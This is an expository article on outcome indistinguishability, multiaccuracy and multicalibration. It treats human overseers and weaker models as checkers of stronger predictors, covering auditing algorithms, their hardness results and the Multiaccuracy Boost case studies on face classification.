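# Human overseers and weaker models as the test class in indistinguishability guarantees

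## What does it mean for a predictor to be indistinguishable from reality to a given checker?

Outcome indistinguishability is a standard for judging predictors, which are programs that take a description of a case, such as a patient's file or a loan application, and return the probability that some yes/no outcome will be yes. The standard compares two sets of records. The first pairs each case with its real outcome. The second pairs each case with a simulated outcome, which is yes with the probability the predictor gave. If a checker cannot tell the two sets apart, the predictor is indistinguishable from reality to that checker, though another checker might well succeed. The idea comes from cryptography, where a string of bits counts as random enough if no efficient program can distinguish it from true coin flips. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applied it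 to prediction.

Dwork and her co-authors ask that outcomes generated from the predictor should look like the recorded outcomes, which is something one can check. They were responding to an old puzzle about what a 70% chance of surviving five years means for one patient, who faces those years only once. The usual answer is a frequency: among patients of her type, 70% survive. That works while her file holds only her age and the shape of a tumour, but once it holds her genome, she is the only patient of her type and there is no frequency to use. One can suppose instead that each patient has a true probability of surviving, but nobody ever observes it, and the outcomes alone cannot settle whether the true probabilities are all 0 or 1.

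### The definition

Let x be a case drawn from a fixed distribution, and let y be its real outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The true probability that y = 1 given x is p\*(x). The function p\* can take any form, and it may well be 0 or 1 for every case. The predictor is a function p, and the outcome ỹ drawn from it is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise.

A test A is a procedure that receives a case with an outcome and accepts or rejects, possibly with some coin-flipping of its own. Its advantage is the gap between how often it accepts real outcomes and how often it accepts drawn ones:

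adv(A) = | Pr[A accepts (x, y)] − Pr[A accepts (x, ỹ)] |

The definition uses a set of tests, called the test class, and a tolerance ε. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for that class if adv(A) ≤ ε for every test A in it. For example, a test that accepts 31% of real records and 28% of records with outcomes drawn from the predictor has an advantage of 0.03. If no other test in the class has a larger advantage, the predictor is outcome indistinguishable at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.01.

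A test exposes the predictor if it accepts outcomes drawn from the predictor too often or too rarely, relative to how often it accepts real ones. Acceptance is therefore not a sign of quality here, unlike elsewhere in the study of forecasting, where a good forecast should pass a test as often as possible.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the definition with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either the actual outcomes or outcomes drawn from the program, and it must tell which. In the weakest version, the board never sees the program's predictions. In stronger versions, it sees the prediction for each file, can query the program about any patient, or can inspect the code. A complete guarantee must specify the access level (what the checker may see), the test class, ε, and the distribution of cases.

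Under the definition, the board judges a single file, but a real board would read many. Dwork and colleagues connect the two cases for tests that are circuits of bounded size and that can use queries to the predictor and a sample of real records. They show that if such tests have an advantage of at most ε/m on single cases, their advantage on m cases together stays below ε. The proof replaces real outcomes with ones drawn from the predictor, one file at a time, and adds up the small differences. By this argument, a certificate at 0.01 gives no guarantee for a board that reads a hundred files at once.

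The comparison has to use outcomes because p\* cannot be observed and often cannot feasibly be computed. Dwork and colleagues considered comparing probabilities directly, by giving the checker the true p\*(x) in one case and p(x) in the other, but found this requirement too strong. A very simple test that rejects with probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the stated probability already forces p to be close to p\* whenever the true probabilities are near 0 or 1.

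### The weight of a test

For the weakest access level there is a simpler way to see what a test does. Write A(x,1) for the probability that A accepts case x with outcome yes, and A(x,0) for the probability that it accepts the same case with outcome no. Define the weight of the test at x as

w(x) = A(x,1) − A(x,0).

The weight measures how much the outcome matters to the test on that case, and in which direction. Fix a case x. On a real outcome the test accepts with probability

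p\*(x)·A(x,1) + (1 − p\*(x))·A(x,0) = A(x,0) + p\*(x)·w(x).

On a drawn outcome the same calculation gives A(x,0) + p(x)·w(x). Subtract one from the other, and A(x,0) drops out. What remains is w(x)(p\*(x) − p(x)), and averaging over cases gives

adv(A) = | E[ w(x)(p\*(x) − p(x)) ] |.

*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) states this as a lemma, and Dwork and her co-authors use it inside a proof. Because y equals p\*(x) on average, one can also replace p\*(x) with y. The advantage is then the correlation between the weight and the residual, y − p(x). A checker can compute this residual from real records and the predictions.

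A test that ignores the outcome has weight zero everywhere, so it never has an advantage. Two tests with the same weights have the same advantage. Every function with values between −1 and 1 is the weight of some test. Where the function is positive, the test accepts "yes" outcomes with probability equal to the function's value and never accepts "no" outcomes. Where it is negative, the test accepts "no" outcomes with probability equal to the absolute value and never accepts "yes" outcomes. A test class at this access level is therefore just a set of functions of the case, and the certificate amounts to the claim that the predictor's errors do not correlate with any of them.

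If the class contains every possible test, the best one assigns weight +1 wherever the predictor is too low and −1 wherever it is too high. Its advantage is E|p\*(x) − p(x)|, the average absolute error, which Hu and colleagues note is the most any test can achieve. A predictor is therefore indistinguishable from reality to every test exactly when its average absolute error is small. But constructing the best test requires information about where the predictor errs, which nobody has for a hard prediction problem.

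With a smaller class of tests, a predictor can be hard to distinguish from reality and still have a high average error. This can be a merit, because the choice of class determines which errors count. Hu and colleagues consider a self-driving car that must detect obstructions but has too little training data to get every case right. Missing a parked vehicle is worse than missing some leaves on the road. If the class contains the tests that pick out large obstructions, a predictor with average error 0.2 and maximum advantage 0.01 can be preferable to one where both figures are 0.1.

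### A predictor that passes one class and fails another

In this example, each case has three features, a, b and c, each set to 0 or 1 by an independent fair coin flip. The outcome is yes exactly when a and b differ (a XOR b), so c doesn't affect it. The predictor outputs 1/2 for every case.

One test accepts when a = 1 and the outcome is yes. It accepts a quarter of real records, those with a = 1 and b = 0. It also accepts a quarter of drawn records, those where a = 1 and a fair coin comes up yes, so its advantage is 0. A second test accepts when a XOR b = 1 and the outcome is yes. Every real record with a XOR b = 1 has outcome yes, so this test accepts half of real records but only a quarter of drawn ones, which gives it an advantage of 1/4.

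| The test accepts when | Real outcomes | Drawn outcomes | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 and the outcome is yes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| c = 1 and the outcome is yes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 0 and the outcome is yes | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| a XOR b = 1 and the outcome is yes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| the outcome equals a XOR b | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last test reaches the ceiling because the predictor is off by 1/2 on every case. Yet a checker who examines one feature at a time will find nothing wrong. A checker who examines a and c together will also miss the error, because the pattern shows only when a and b are examined jointly, and b is a fair coin to anyone who doesn't look at it. Both certificates would be correct: the predictor is perfectly indistinguishable (ε = 0) for tests whose weight depends on one feature, and ε is no smaller than 1/2 when all tests are allowed.

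The remedy is obvious with three features but less so with many. If the outcome depended in the same way on whether an odd number of twenty features equal 1, every test whose weight ignores even one of the twenty would have advantage zero. Dwork and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which half of all cases are certain to end in yes and half in no, but no efficient procedure can guess which half a case belongs to noticeably better than a coin flip. Every outcome is then fully determined, yet predicting 1/2 for every case is still the best model that anyone with bounded computing power could achieve.

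### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Three older-sounding properties of predictors turn out to be forms of indistinguishability, and they differ in what the checker gets to look at.

Calibration is the most familiar example. A predictor is calibrated if, for each value v it outputs, the outcome is yes in a fraction v of the cases that receive v. For example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), restates this as a property of pairs. The predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pair (p(x), y) has the same distribution as the pair (p(x), ỹ), where y is the real outcome and ỹ is an outcome drawn to be yes with probability p(x). The predictions are the same in both pairs, so the distributions match when real outcomes, like drawn ones, are yes with probability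 v among the cases with prediction v. Calibration is thus indistinguishability to a checker who sees only the prediction and the outcome. Such a checker is easy to satisfy, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Two calibrated forecasters can also give 60% and 30% for the same day without contradiction, because each averages over a different set of days.

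Multiaccuracy comes from the other side: the checker sees the case but not the prediction. Let C be a class of functions c with values between −1 and 1. The predictor is multiaccurate for C if

| E[ c(x)(y − p(x)) ] | ≤ ε for every c in C.

By the weight identity this is outcome indistinguishability at the weakest access level, with C as the set of weights. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum studied the property in 2018, in work on fairness to subgroups, and called it "multi-AE", as *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) recalls. It had appeared earlier in complexity theory, according to Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, who trace the general idea back to Turing's imitation game. (They code outcomes as +1 and −1, so the weight of a test in their paper carries an extra factor of one half.)

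When c is 1 on the members of some subgroup and 0 elsewhere, the quantity on the left is the subgroup's share of the population times the predictor's average error within it. Multiaccuracy for a class of subgroups therefore means that predictions are right on average in each of them. But a large error in a small subgroup can go undetected. Suppose the predictor overstates risk by 20 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of the population. The matching test's advantage is 0.002, so the predictor could still be certified at ε = 0.01. To keep the average error below α in every subgroup, Dwork and colleagues have to set ε to α times the smallest subgroup's share of the population. To derive indistinguishability from multiaccuracy, they turn each test into two subgroups, the cases it would accept with a yes and the cases it would accept with a no. Multiaccuracy to within ε/2 on both keeps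 the test's advantage below ε.

A predictor can be right on average while doing no better than guessing on individual cases. Casacuberta and colleagues give an example in which each case is a long string of fair bits and the outcome is the last bit. The predictor always gives the first bit as its prediction, with certainty. The tests treat all positions in the string alike, so only the number of ones matters. Swapping the first and last bits doesn't change that number, so every such test has advantage exactly zero, even though the predictor is wrong on half of the cases.

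A checker that also sees the prediction can detect the guessing. The test "the prediction was 1 and the outcome is yes" accepts a quarter of the real records and half of those whose outcomes are drawn from the predictions. Multicalibration rules out such failures by requiring calibration inside every subgroup of a class, which means that among the members of a subgroup who receive the prediction v, about a fraction v have outcome yes. One can think of it as multiaccuracy over finer groups, each consisting of the members of a subgroup who received the same prediction. In the matching form of indistinguishability, the test receives the case, its outcome and its prediction. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) describes the task as telling genuine triples of this kind from modelled ones, for a class of tests fixed in advance.

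Multicalibration matches this form of indistinguishability less tightly, in quantitative terms, than multiaccuracy does. Predictions must be rounded to m levels, and slices that make up too small a part of their subgroup must be left out, because a modest data set can't show whether they are calibrated. To get calibration within α in subgroups that make up at least a share γ of the population, the proof by Dwork and colleagues requires an advantage of at most α²γ/m. With ten levels, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, that is 0.0001. An auditor who has ruled out advantages above one percent would need a bound 100 times smaller to conclude from this theorem that the predictor is calibrated to within 0.1 on subgroups that make up a tenth of the population.

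A checker that sees the predictions can still miss some failures. The predictor in the XOR example outputs the same value for every case, so there is only one slice to check, and half the outcomes are yes in each of the six subgroups defined by a single feature (a = 1, a = 0, and so on). The predictor is therefore perfectly multicalibrated for those subgroups, even though its predictions carry no information about the outcome.

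### When the checker is a person or a weaker model

The mathematics works for any class of tests. One reason to use a class that represents a person, or a model weaker than the predictor, is that these may be the only checkers available. If the predictor is better than its overseers, they cannot measure its error against p\* because they do not have p\*. They can still test whether they can distinguish its predictions from reality.

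*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on the AI alignment site Arbital, gives an informal version of this idea. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if you believe its estimate will be 10% too high, your reasoning has gone wrong, because the superintelligence had access to whatever led you to that correction and would already have made it. Yudkowsky compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares, which can be badly wrong and do undergo sharp corrections, but people cannot reliably predict the direction of those corrections.

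The entry doesn't mention tests or ε, and it covers estimates in general, not only probabilities. For yes/no outcomes, however, its definition translates closely into one about tests. A person who believes that the predictor runs too low on some cases and too high on others has in effect chosen a weight of +1 on the first, −1 on the second, and 0 where she has no opinion. If her beliefs are right on balance, E[w(x)(p\*(x) − p(x))] is positive, and this expectation is the test's advantage. People cannot predict the direction of the predictor's errors if the expectation is near zero for every weight they can work out. Epistemic efficiency relative to people is therefore outcome indistinguishability for the class of tests people can work out, with "within a domain" in place of the distribution of cases.

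Efficiency is therefore weaker evidence of ability than it may sound. Yudkowsky argues that ability leads to efficiency, because a mind that can make any correction a human could think of will leave none of those corrections to be made. But a predictor can be efficient without any ability. In the XOR example, the predictor that always outputs 1/2 is perfectly efficient relative to a checker who looks at one feature at a time.

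The phrase "relative to you" also allows the comparison class to vary, which the entry's main theme doesn't require. In the discussion below the entry, one commenter objects that few arguments about superintelligence rest on efficiency relative to all of humanity, which roughly means being smarter than people in every way. But the commenter is willing to assume, as a first step, "epistemic efficiency with respect to an average college graduate", which is the same property with a smaller class. The class could also be a panel of physicians or last year's language model, and each choice would give a different guarantee, possibly for the same predictor.

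None of these checkers comes with a list of weights, so somebody has to choose a class of functions to represent them. Whether anyone can then find a test in that class that distinguishes the predictor from reality is a separate problem. The simplest class is a list of subgroups, such as women over 65, that people name in advance because they care about them or suspect trouble there. A much larger class is the set of all small circuits, meaning every test that a computation of bounded size can carry out on the recorded features, whether or not anybody has thought of it. An intermediate choice is the set of functions, such as weighted sums, of the features that a weaker model computes when it processes the case, so that the tests can use whatever that model has learned to represent.

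## How can a weak auditor find the errors of a predictor it cannot match?

An auditor searches a test class for a test with a large advantage. It can succeed even if it is far worse than the predictor at predicting outcomes, because it works from records whose outcomes are already known and only has to find some pattern in the predictor's errors.

Strong predictors do leave such patterns. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) simulated data with two group attributes, representing gender and ethnicity, and fitted both random forests and linear models. The forests were often more accurate overall but could be more biased within the groups. A linear fit makes the average residual zero in every group included among its features, which a random forest does not guarantee. An auditor who can only fit linear models may therefore be able to correct a more accurate predictor.

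### The auditing problem

The auditor receives a sample of records, each with a case x, its outcome y and the prediction p(x). The task has two thresholds, ρ and a smaller number τ. If any test in the class has an advantage of at least ρ, the auditor must, with high probability, produce a test with an advantage of at least τ. If no test reaches τ, it must report that it found nothing. If the best test reaches τ but not ρ, either answer is acceptable. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a definition of this form for classifiers that should treat subgroups alike. The auditor in that paper need not receive all the features that the classifier uses, or even know that they exist. For example, a credit-scoring company may use consumer data that it does not disclose.

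An auditor can easily check a short list of named subgroups. It averages the residuals in each subgroup, multiplies by the subgroup's share of the population and looks for a large number. But thirty yes/no features define more than a billion combinations. The main obstacle is computing time rather than data, since the sample needed to estimate the averages for all 2^d combinations of d features grows only in proportion to d, as Kearns and colleagues note. Brute force is still feasible when each subgroup fixes only a few features. A hundred yes/no features give about 63 million subgroups that fix the values of exactly four, and a computer can check them one by one. If a subgroup may fix any number of features, there are far too many to check.

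### Learning from the residuals

Instead of checking every test, the auditor can learn one. A weak agnostic learner receives cases with labels between −1 and 1. If some function c in the class C has a correlation E[c(x)·label] of at least ρ with the labels, the learner returns a function h with a correlation of at least τ. "Agnostic" means the labels need not follow any function in the class, and "weak" means h may be barely better than guessing. Suppose the labels are all +1 or −1 and the best function in the class matches 55% of them, a correlation of 0.1. A learner with τ = 0.02 may then return a function that matches only 51%.

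This learner becomes an auditor when its labels are the residuals y − p(x). If a test has weight c and advantage ρ, then c has correlation ρ or −ρ with the residuals, and in the second case −c has correlation ρ. So if the class contains such a test, the learner returns a function h whose correlation with the residuals is at least τ, and h is itself the weight of a test with that advantage. A learner that accepts only the labels +1 and −1 can replace a residual r by +1 with probability (1 + r)/2 and by −1 otherwise, which leaves every correlation the same on average. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) allows h to lie outside the class, so the learner could use a neural network even if the class consists of small decision trees. Kearns and colleagues require h to belong to the class, so their auditor always returns a subgroup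 that the class describes.

Conversely, an auditor that works for every predictor can solve any learning problem with yes/no labels. The auditor is given those labels as outcomes, along with a predictor that outputs 1/2 for every case. The residual is +1/2 on each yes and −1/2 on each no, so any test with a large advantage correlates with the labels, and finding one solves the learning problem. Kearns and colleagues proved both directions for statistical parity, the requirement that a classifier accept the same share of every subgroup. In their setting, the learner tries to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes, and each conversion loses about a factor of two in the thresholds.

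Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that building a multicalibrated predictor directly is no easier than auditing one. Suppose a function c in the class correlates with the outcomes, so that E[c(x)(y − 1/2)] = ρ. A multicalibrated predictor p has almost the same correlation with c, so E[c(x)(p(x) − 1/2)] is also about ρ, and the average of (p(x) − 1/2)² must be at least about ρ². Since p is calibrated, that average equals the correlation between p(x) − 1/2 and y − 1/2, so p itself solves the weak learning problem.

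### Which classes are hard to search

Agnostic learning has a reputation for difficulty, and because of the equivalence every hardness result about it is also a result about auditing. Under standard complexity assumptions, Kearns and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time auditor works on every distribution of cases for any of these classes:

- conjunctions of yes/no attributes, such as "female, over 65 and self-employed", of any length;
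- linear threshold functions, also called halfspaces, which pick out the cases where a weighted sum of the features exceeds a cutoff;
- polynomial threshold functions of bounded degree, which do the same with products of features.

A person can write down any member of these simple classes in a line and check it in a moment. For multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to |C|, the number of subgroups in the class. They also show, under cryptographic assumptions, that in general the time must grow at least as fast as |C|^t for some constant t above zero. Better algorithms might reduce the exponent, but they cannot make the time depend only on the logarithm of |C|, as the amount of data needed does.

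An XOR pattern over twenty features is hard to find because a search that adds one feature at a time shows no progress until it includes all twenty.

All of this concerns the worst case. Practitioners routinely fit models that are hard to fit in theory, and Kearns and colleagues took the same approach to auditing. They used linear regression in place of the ideal learner and trained classifiers on a data set about crime in American communities. As far as their auditor could detect, training brought false positive rates close together across all subgroups definable by a linear threshold on 18 protected attributes.

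### The audit-and-update loop

An auditor that finds a test has also found a correction. The weight h is positive where the predictor tends to run too low and negative where it tends to run too high, so adding a small multiple of h to the predictions should help. Repeating this gives a loop:

1. Draw labelled cases and compute the residuals y − p(x).
2. Run the auditor on them to get a function h with values between −1 and 1.
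3. Estimate E[h(x)(y − p(x))] on cases that the auditor did not use. If it is below ε, stop.
4. Otherwise replace p(x) by p(x) + εh(x), cut off at 0 and 1, and go back to step 1.

Why should the loop ever end? Correcting one subgroup can spoil the predictions for another that overlaps with it, and one can imagine the auditor chasing errors in circles. The proof that it doesn't uses a potential, a quantity that falls by a fixed amount in every round and cannot fall below zero. Here it is the mean squared distance to the true probabilities,

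Φ(p) = E[(p\*(x) − p(x))²].

A step of size η in the direction h changes it to

Φ(p + ηh) = Φ(p) − 2η·E[h(x)(p\*(x) − p(x))] + η²·E[h(x)²].

The first expectation is the test's advantage, which is at least ε, and the second is at most 1. With η = ε, each update therefore reduces the distance by at least 2ε² − ε² = ε². Clipping the predictions to between 0 and 1 cannot move them further from p\*, which lies in that range. Since Φ is at most 1 at the start, the loop makes at most 1/ε² updates. For ε = 0.01 that is 10,000 updates, or 2,500 if the starting predictor is 1/2 everywhere, because Φ is then at most 1/4 at the start.

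Nobody can compute Φ, but the mean squared error on recorded outcomes, E[(y − p(x))²], exceeds Φ by an amount that does not depend on p, so any change to p changes both by the same amount. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, use this to reverse the argument. They keep updating until no available update would reduce the squared error by more than a small amount α. At that point, no weight between −1 and 1 that the updates can use has a correlation above √α with the residuals, because an update using that weight would reduce the error by more than α.

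In the XOR example, where every prediction is 1/2, Φ starts at 0.25. Suppose the auditor finds the test that accepts when a XOR b = 1 and the outcome is yes, which has an advantage of 1/4. A step of 1/4 raises the prediction to 3/4 where a and b differ. The squared distance drops from 1/4 to 1/16 there and stays at 1/4 elsewhere, so Φ falls to about 0.156. This drop of about 0.094 is more than the guaranteed 0.0625 because the weight is zero on half of the cases, which makes E[h²] only 1/2. In the next round, the larger error is on the other half, where the prediction is still 1/2 and the outcome is always no. A step down to 1/4 there brings Φ to 0.0625. An auditor limited to one feature at a time would have stopped before the first update and left Φ at 0.25.

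So the auditor never has to predict well. In each round it finds one crude direction in which to correct the predictor, and the predictor accumulates these corrections. The finished predictor is the original plus a limited number of functions of the kind that the auditor can find. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude from this that, however complicated p\* may be, some multicalibrated predictor is only modestly more complex than the subgroups in the class. They also show that one can start from any existing model, such as a neural network, and make it multicalibrated to within α without increasing its mean squared distance to p\* by more than 6α. In the loop for multicalibration, unlike the one above, the auditor searches within slices of cases that received similar predictions.

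It also needs more care with data. Every update moves cases between slices, so the questions in one round depend on the answers in the last, while the usual guarantees for sample estimates require the questions to be fixed in advance. Drawing a new sample for each round solves this problem but takes more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead answer the auditor's queries with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any answer can depend on a single record. For α = 0.1 and subgroups that make up at least a tenth of the population, this lowers the bound on the number of records needed from the order of 10^12 log |C| to the order of 10^7 log |C|. Even the lower bound is far more records than most audits have, though such bounds are usually pessimistic.

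### Multiaccuracy Boost

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, turned the loop into a practical tool, Multiaccuracy Boost. It needs only the classifier's outputs and a fairly small set of labelled cases, the audit set. In each round, the auditor fits the residuals separately on all cases, on those the original classifier labelled positive, and on those it labelled negative. The tool then applies the strongest of the three corrections, multiplying the predictions by a factor instead of adding to them. The auditors were ordinary regression methods, either ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features while keeping the weights small, or a decision tree with at most five levels of splits.

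Splitting the cases by the original label supports a property that Kim and colleagues call "do no harm". If the auditor checks a subgroup that makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, and the loop runs until α ≤ βγ, the subgroup's final error rate is at most three times its original rate plus 4β. For a subgroup that is a tenth of the population and has an original error rate of 2%, running the loop until α = 0.001 guarantees only that the final rate is at most 10%. Kim and colleagues consider the bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice.

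Kim and colleagues modelled their main case study on an investigation by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which had found that commercial programs for classifying gender in photographs did much worse on dark-skinned women. They trained a network on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, where it reached 98.4% accuracy, and then audited it on two other collections. LFW+a had a demographic make-up similar to the training data. PPB, from the original investigation, was balanced by gender and skin colour but had only 855 faces for auditing and 415 for testing. The auditor received no information about race or gender. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the network's last two layers on the audit set, which requires access to its internals.

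The second study predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, with 3,017 people in the audit set. The third used the records of 40,000 people in the UK Biobank, a medical database, with an invented disease that depended on their features differently for each combination of sex and age group. In both, the alternative was to train a separate network for each subgroup on the audit set, which requires knowing each person's subgroup. The table gives error rates in percent.

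| Data and group | Original | After the boost | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a, women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| LFW+a, men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| LFW+a, black women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| PPB, everyone | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| PPB, dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Income, everyone | 19.3 | 14.7 | 19.7 |
| Biobank, everyone | 18.9 | 16.0 | 19.5 |
| Biobank, older women | 36.8 | 26.5 | 37.6 |

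In the face studies, a simple regression with no access to the network and no group labels removed more than half of the errors on the worst-served groups, in seven rounds on LFW+a and five on PPB. But the error rate for men more than quadrupled on LFW+a and rose from 0.4% to 1.8% on PPB. Kim and colleagues report that overall error on LFW+a fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but that collection is 79% men, and weighting the published rates for men and women accordingly gives about 4.9%. Retraining had lower overall error than the boost on both collections, but the gap narrowed as the audit set shrank, and the boost could do better with very few labelled faces. It is uncertain how far the results carry over to well-trained models, since Kim and colleagues concede that part of the improvement may come from imperfect training of the originals.

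The choice of features also affected the results. The ridge regression used a short numerical code for each picture, produced by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. Kim and colleagues compared this with using the classifier's own last two layers. On PPB, the error after the boost was 3.9% with the autoencoder's code, and 4.3% and 5.1% with the two layers. They suggest that a network trained to recognise gender on unbalanced data may discard information such as skin colour, which an auditor needs to see who is being misjudged. This is plausible, but the differences are only a few faces, since the error rates amount to about 16, 18 and 21 mistakes out of 415. On LFW+a, the autoencoder's code gave better results for women and worse results for men.

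The size of an auditor's output h(x) can also show a person where the predictor goes wrong. In the first round on PPB, the three highest-scoring faces were all women, and the lowest-scoring ones were men in suits. In the second round, after one correction, the top faces were all dark-skinned women. A developer could have learned from this which photographs to collect, even without demographic labels.

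### What a passed audit certifies

When the loop stops, the predictor has passed the audit, which Kim and colleagues define relative to a learning algorithm. A predictor passes if the function that the algorithm returns has a correlation of at most α with the residuals. This bounds the correlation for that one function. It guarantees multiaccuracy for the whole class that the auditor searched only if the algorithm is a weak agnostic learner for that class, meaning that it returns a function correlated with the residuals whenever the class contains one that is substantially correlated with them.

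An auditor can easily miss a test that it is able to express. If a predictor's errors follow the pattern a XOR b, a decision tree with two levels of splits can represent that pattern. But the usual algorithms grow a tree one split at a time, choosing the feature that most reduces the error, and neither a nor b reduces it on its own. With three features, the algorithm may pick a or b by luck and find the pattern at the second split. With several hundred, it probably won't, and the predictor then passes an audit that it would fail if someone tried every tree.

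The guarantee can also cover more functions than the auditor searches. If the residuals have zero correlation with two functions, they have zero correlation with their sum. Ye and Li show that, in the limit of infinitely many rounds, the residuals have zero correlation with every function that sums of functions from the auditor's class can equal or approximate. This adds little for a fixed list of subgroups, only weighted sums of those subgroups, but it adds a lot for one-split trees on a single numerical feature, because sums of such trees can approximate any reasonable curve.

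But Ye and Li's result requires that, in every round, the auditor pick a function with at least a fixed fraction κ of the best correlation available in this larger class, after scaling all functions to the same size. If κ = 0.1, a loop that stops at 0.01 has ruled out only scaled correlations above 0.1. If κ is unknown, we again have to assume that the auditor is a good learner, which the hardness results put in doubt. Without the condition, their guarantee covers only the functions that the auditor returned in the last round and weighted averages of them.

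Globus-Harris and Livni Navon start instead with the class B that the certificate should cover, and ask what the auditor must be able to search. Each round of their procedure receives the previous prediction as an extra feature. If the search covers every update that adds a multiple of some b in B, the result is multiaccurate for B. If it can also restrict an update to cases whose current prediction falls in a given interval, rounding the final predictions makes them multicalibrated. Restricting updates by the value of b as well gives a stronger form of multicalibration. The searched class must therefore be richer than B, and the procedure must come close to the best update in that class each round, so it still assumes a capable learner.

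Knowledge about the data might replace that assumption, since the hardness results allow for any distribution of cases and real distributions may be easier to audit. In *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) studied audits for statistical parity when the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They note that linear regression, the stand-in used in earlier experiments, has no guarantee for halfspaces. Boosting weak learners into strong ones doesn't help either, because it re-weights the data between rounds, and re-weighted Gaussian data are generally no longer Gaussian. Hsu and colleagues used a different reduction to get the first algorithm that provably audits halfspaces through the centre of the distribution, in polynomial time for any fixed precision. An auditor can also test whether the data have the properties that such algorithms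 rely on.

But a halfspace through the centre of a Gaussian always contains half of the population, so this audit doesn't directly test any subgroup as small as 5%. Hsu and colleagues proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a nontrivial audit of halfspaces with arbitrary cutoffs, which include the small ones, even with Gaussian features. Auditing remains hard even if the auditor only has to report that a mistreated subgroup exists, without identifying it.

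An auditor who gains nothing from changing the data may still gain from changing the tests. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) considers predictors that choose among k labels, and tests such as "the total probability given to animals is above 0.3". Auditing for all tests with sharp cutoffs like this one is as hard as agnostically learning halfspaces. If the weight of a test may change only gradually as the predictions change, an audit with tolerance α takes time k^O(1/α), which is polynomial in k for a fixed tolerance. The exponent grows as the tolerance shrinks, and the paper shows that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can avoid some growth in the exponent.

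## What changes when the checker may see predictions, query the predictor or read its code?

The auditors described so far worked from a table of cases, outcomes and predictions. A checker may have less access than that or much more, which determines the tests it can run and affects how large a predictor must be to pass them. Some predictor of modest size always passes if the checker sees at most the predictions on the cases it is given, but there may be no such predictor if the checker can also query it on cases of its own choosing.

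### The four access levels

The medical board of Dwork and colleagues always receives a patient's file x with an outcome, real or drawn. What else it receives depends on the level:

- With no access, the board sees only the file and the outcome.
- With sample access, it also sees p(x), the program's prediction for that patient.
- With query access, it can obtain the program's prediction for any file, including one it makes up. It might change the patient's age by ten years, for example, to see how the prediction moves.
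- With code access, it receives a full description of the program.

Each level allows every test that the level before it allows. A board that sees predictions can ignore them, one that can query the predictor can obtain p(x) with a single query, and one that has the code can run it to answer its own queries. But running the code takes at least as much computation as the predictor does, so a test of fixed size cannot run a larger predictor. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the tests at the code level grow with the length of the predictor's description.

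Queries add power only if the board can choose them after reading the file. Suppose a board can query the program for as long as it likes, but must then write its findings on one page and give up its access before the first file arrives. (Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack.) If the page holds t bits, there are 2^t possible pages, and a board holding any one of them is a sample-access test with that page built in. A predictor that fools all of these tests also fools the board, whatever it wrote. An audit against this larger class needs only slightly more data, because the number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, and the pages add only about t to that logarithm. If the board also doesn't see p(x) for each file, its page gives it no advantage over a board with no access.

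### Turning tests into subgroups and back

Multiaccuracy corresponds to no access and multicalibration to sample access. The proof is a recipe for translating in both directions.

Each subgroup S defines a test A_S, which accepts when the case is in S and the outcome is yes. As in the first section, the test's advantage is the subgroup's share of the population times the size of the average error in S.

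In the other direction, a deterministic test A defines two subgroups, S₁ (the cases it accepts when the outcome is yes) and S₀ (the cases it accepts when the outcome is no). The test's weight is 1 on cases only in S₁, −1 on cases only in S₀, and 0 elsewhere. To bound the test's advantage, multiply each subgroup's share of cases by the size of its average error, then add the two products. The advantage is at most this sum.

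For example, a board might accept the files of patients over 65 who survived and of younger patients who died. If patients over 65 make up 40% of the files, and the program gives them an average survival chance of 50%, suppose 56% of them survive. For younger patients, the average prediction is 80% and 75% survive. The test accepts 0.4 × 0.56 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 37.4% of real files and 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 32% of drawn ones. Its advantage is 0.054, with 0.024 coming from the older patients and 0.030 from the younger ones.

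Translating the test A_S back into subgroups gives S₁ = S and S₀ = ∅, so it recovers the original subgroup and adds only the empty set. Running A_S takes hardly more computation than deciding who belongs to S, so small tests correspond to subgroups with simple definitions.

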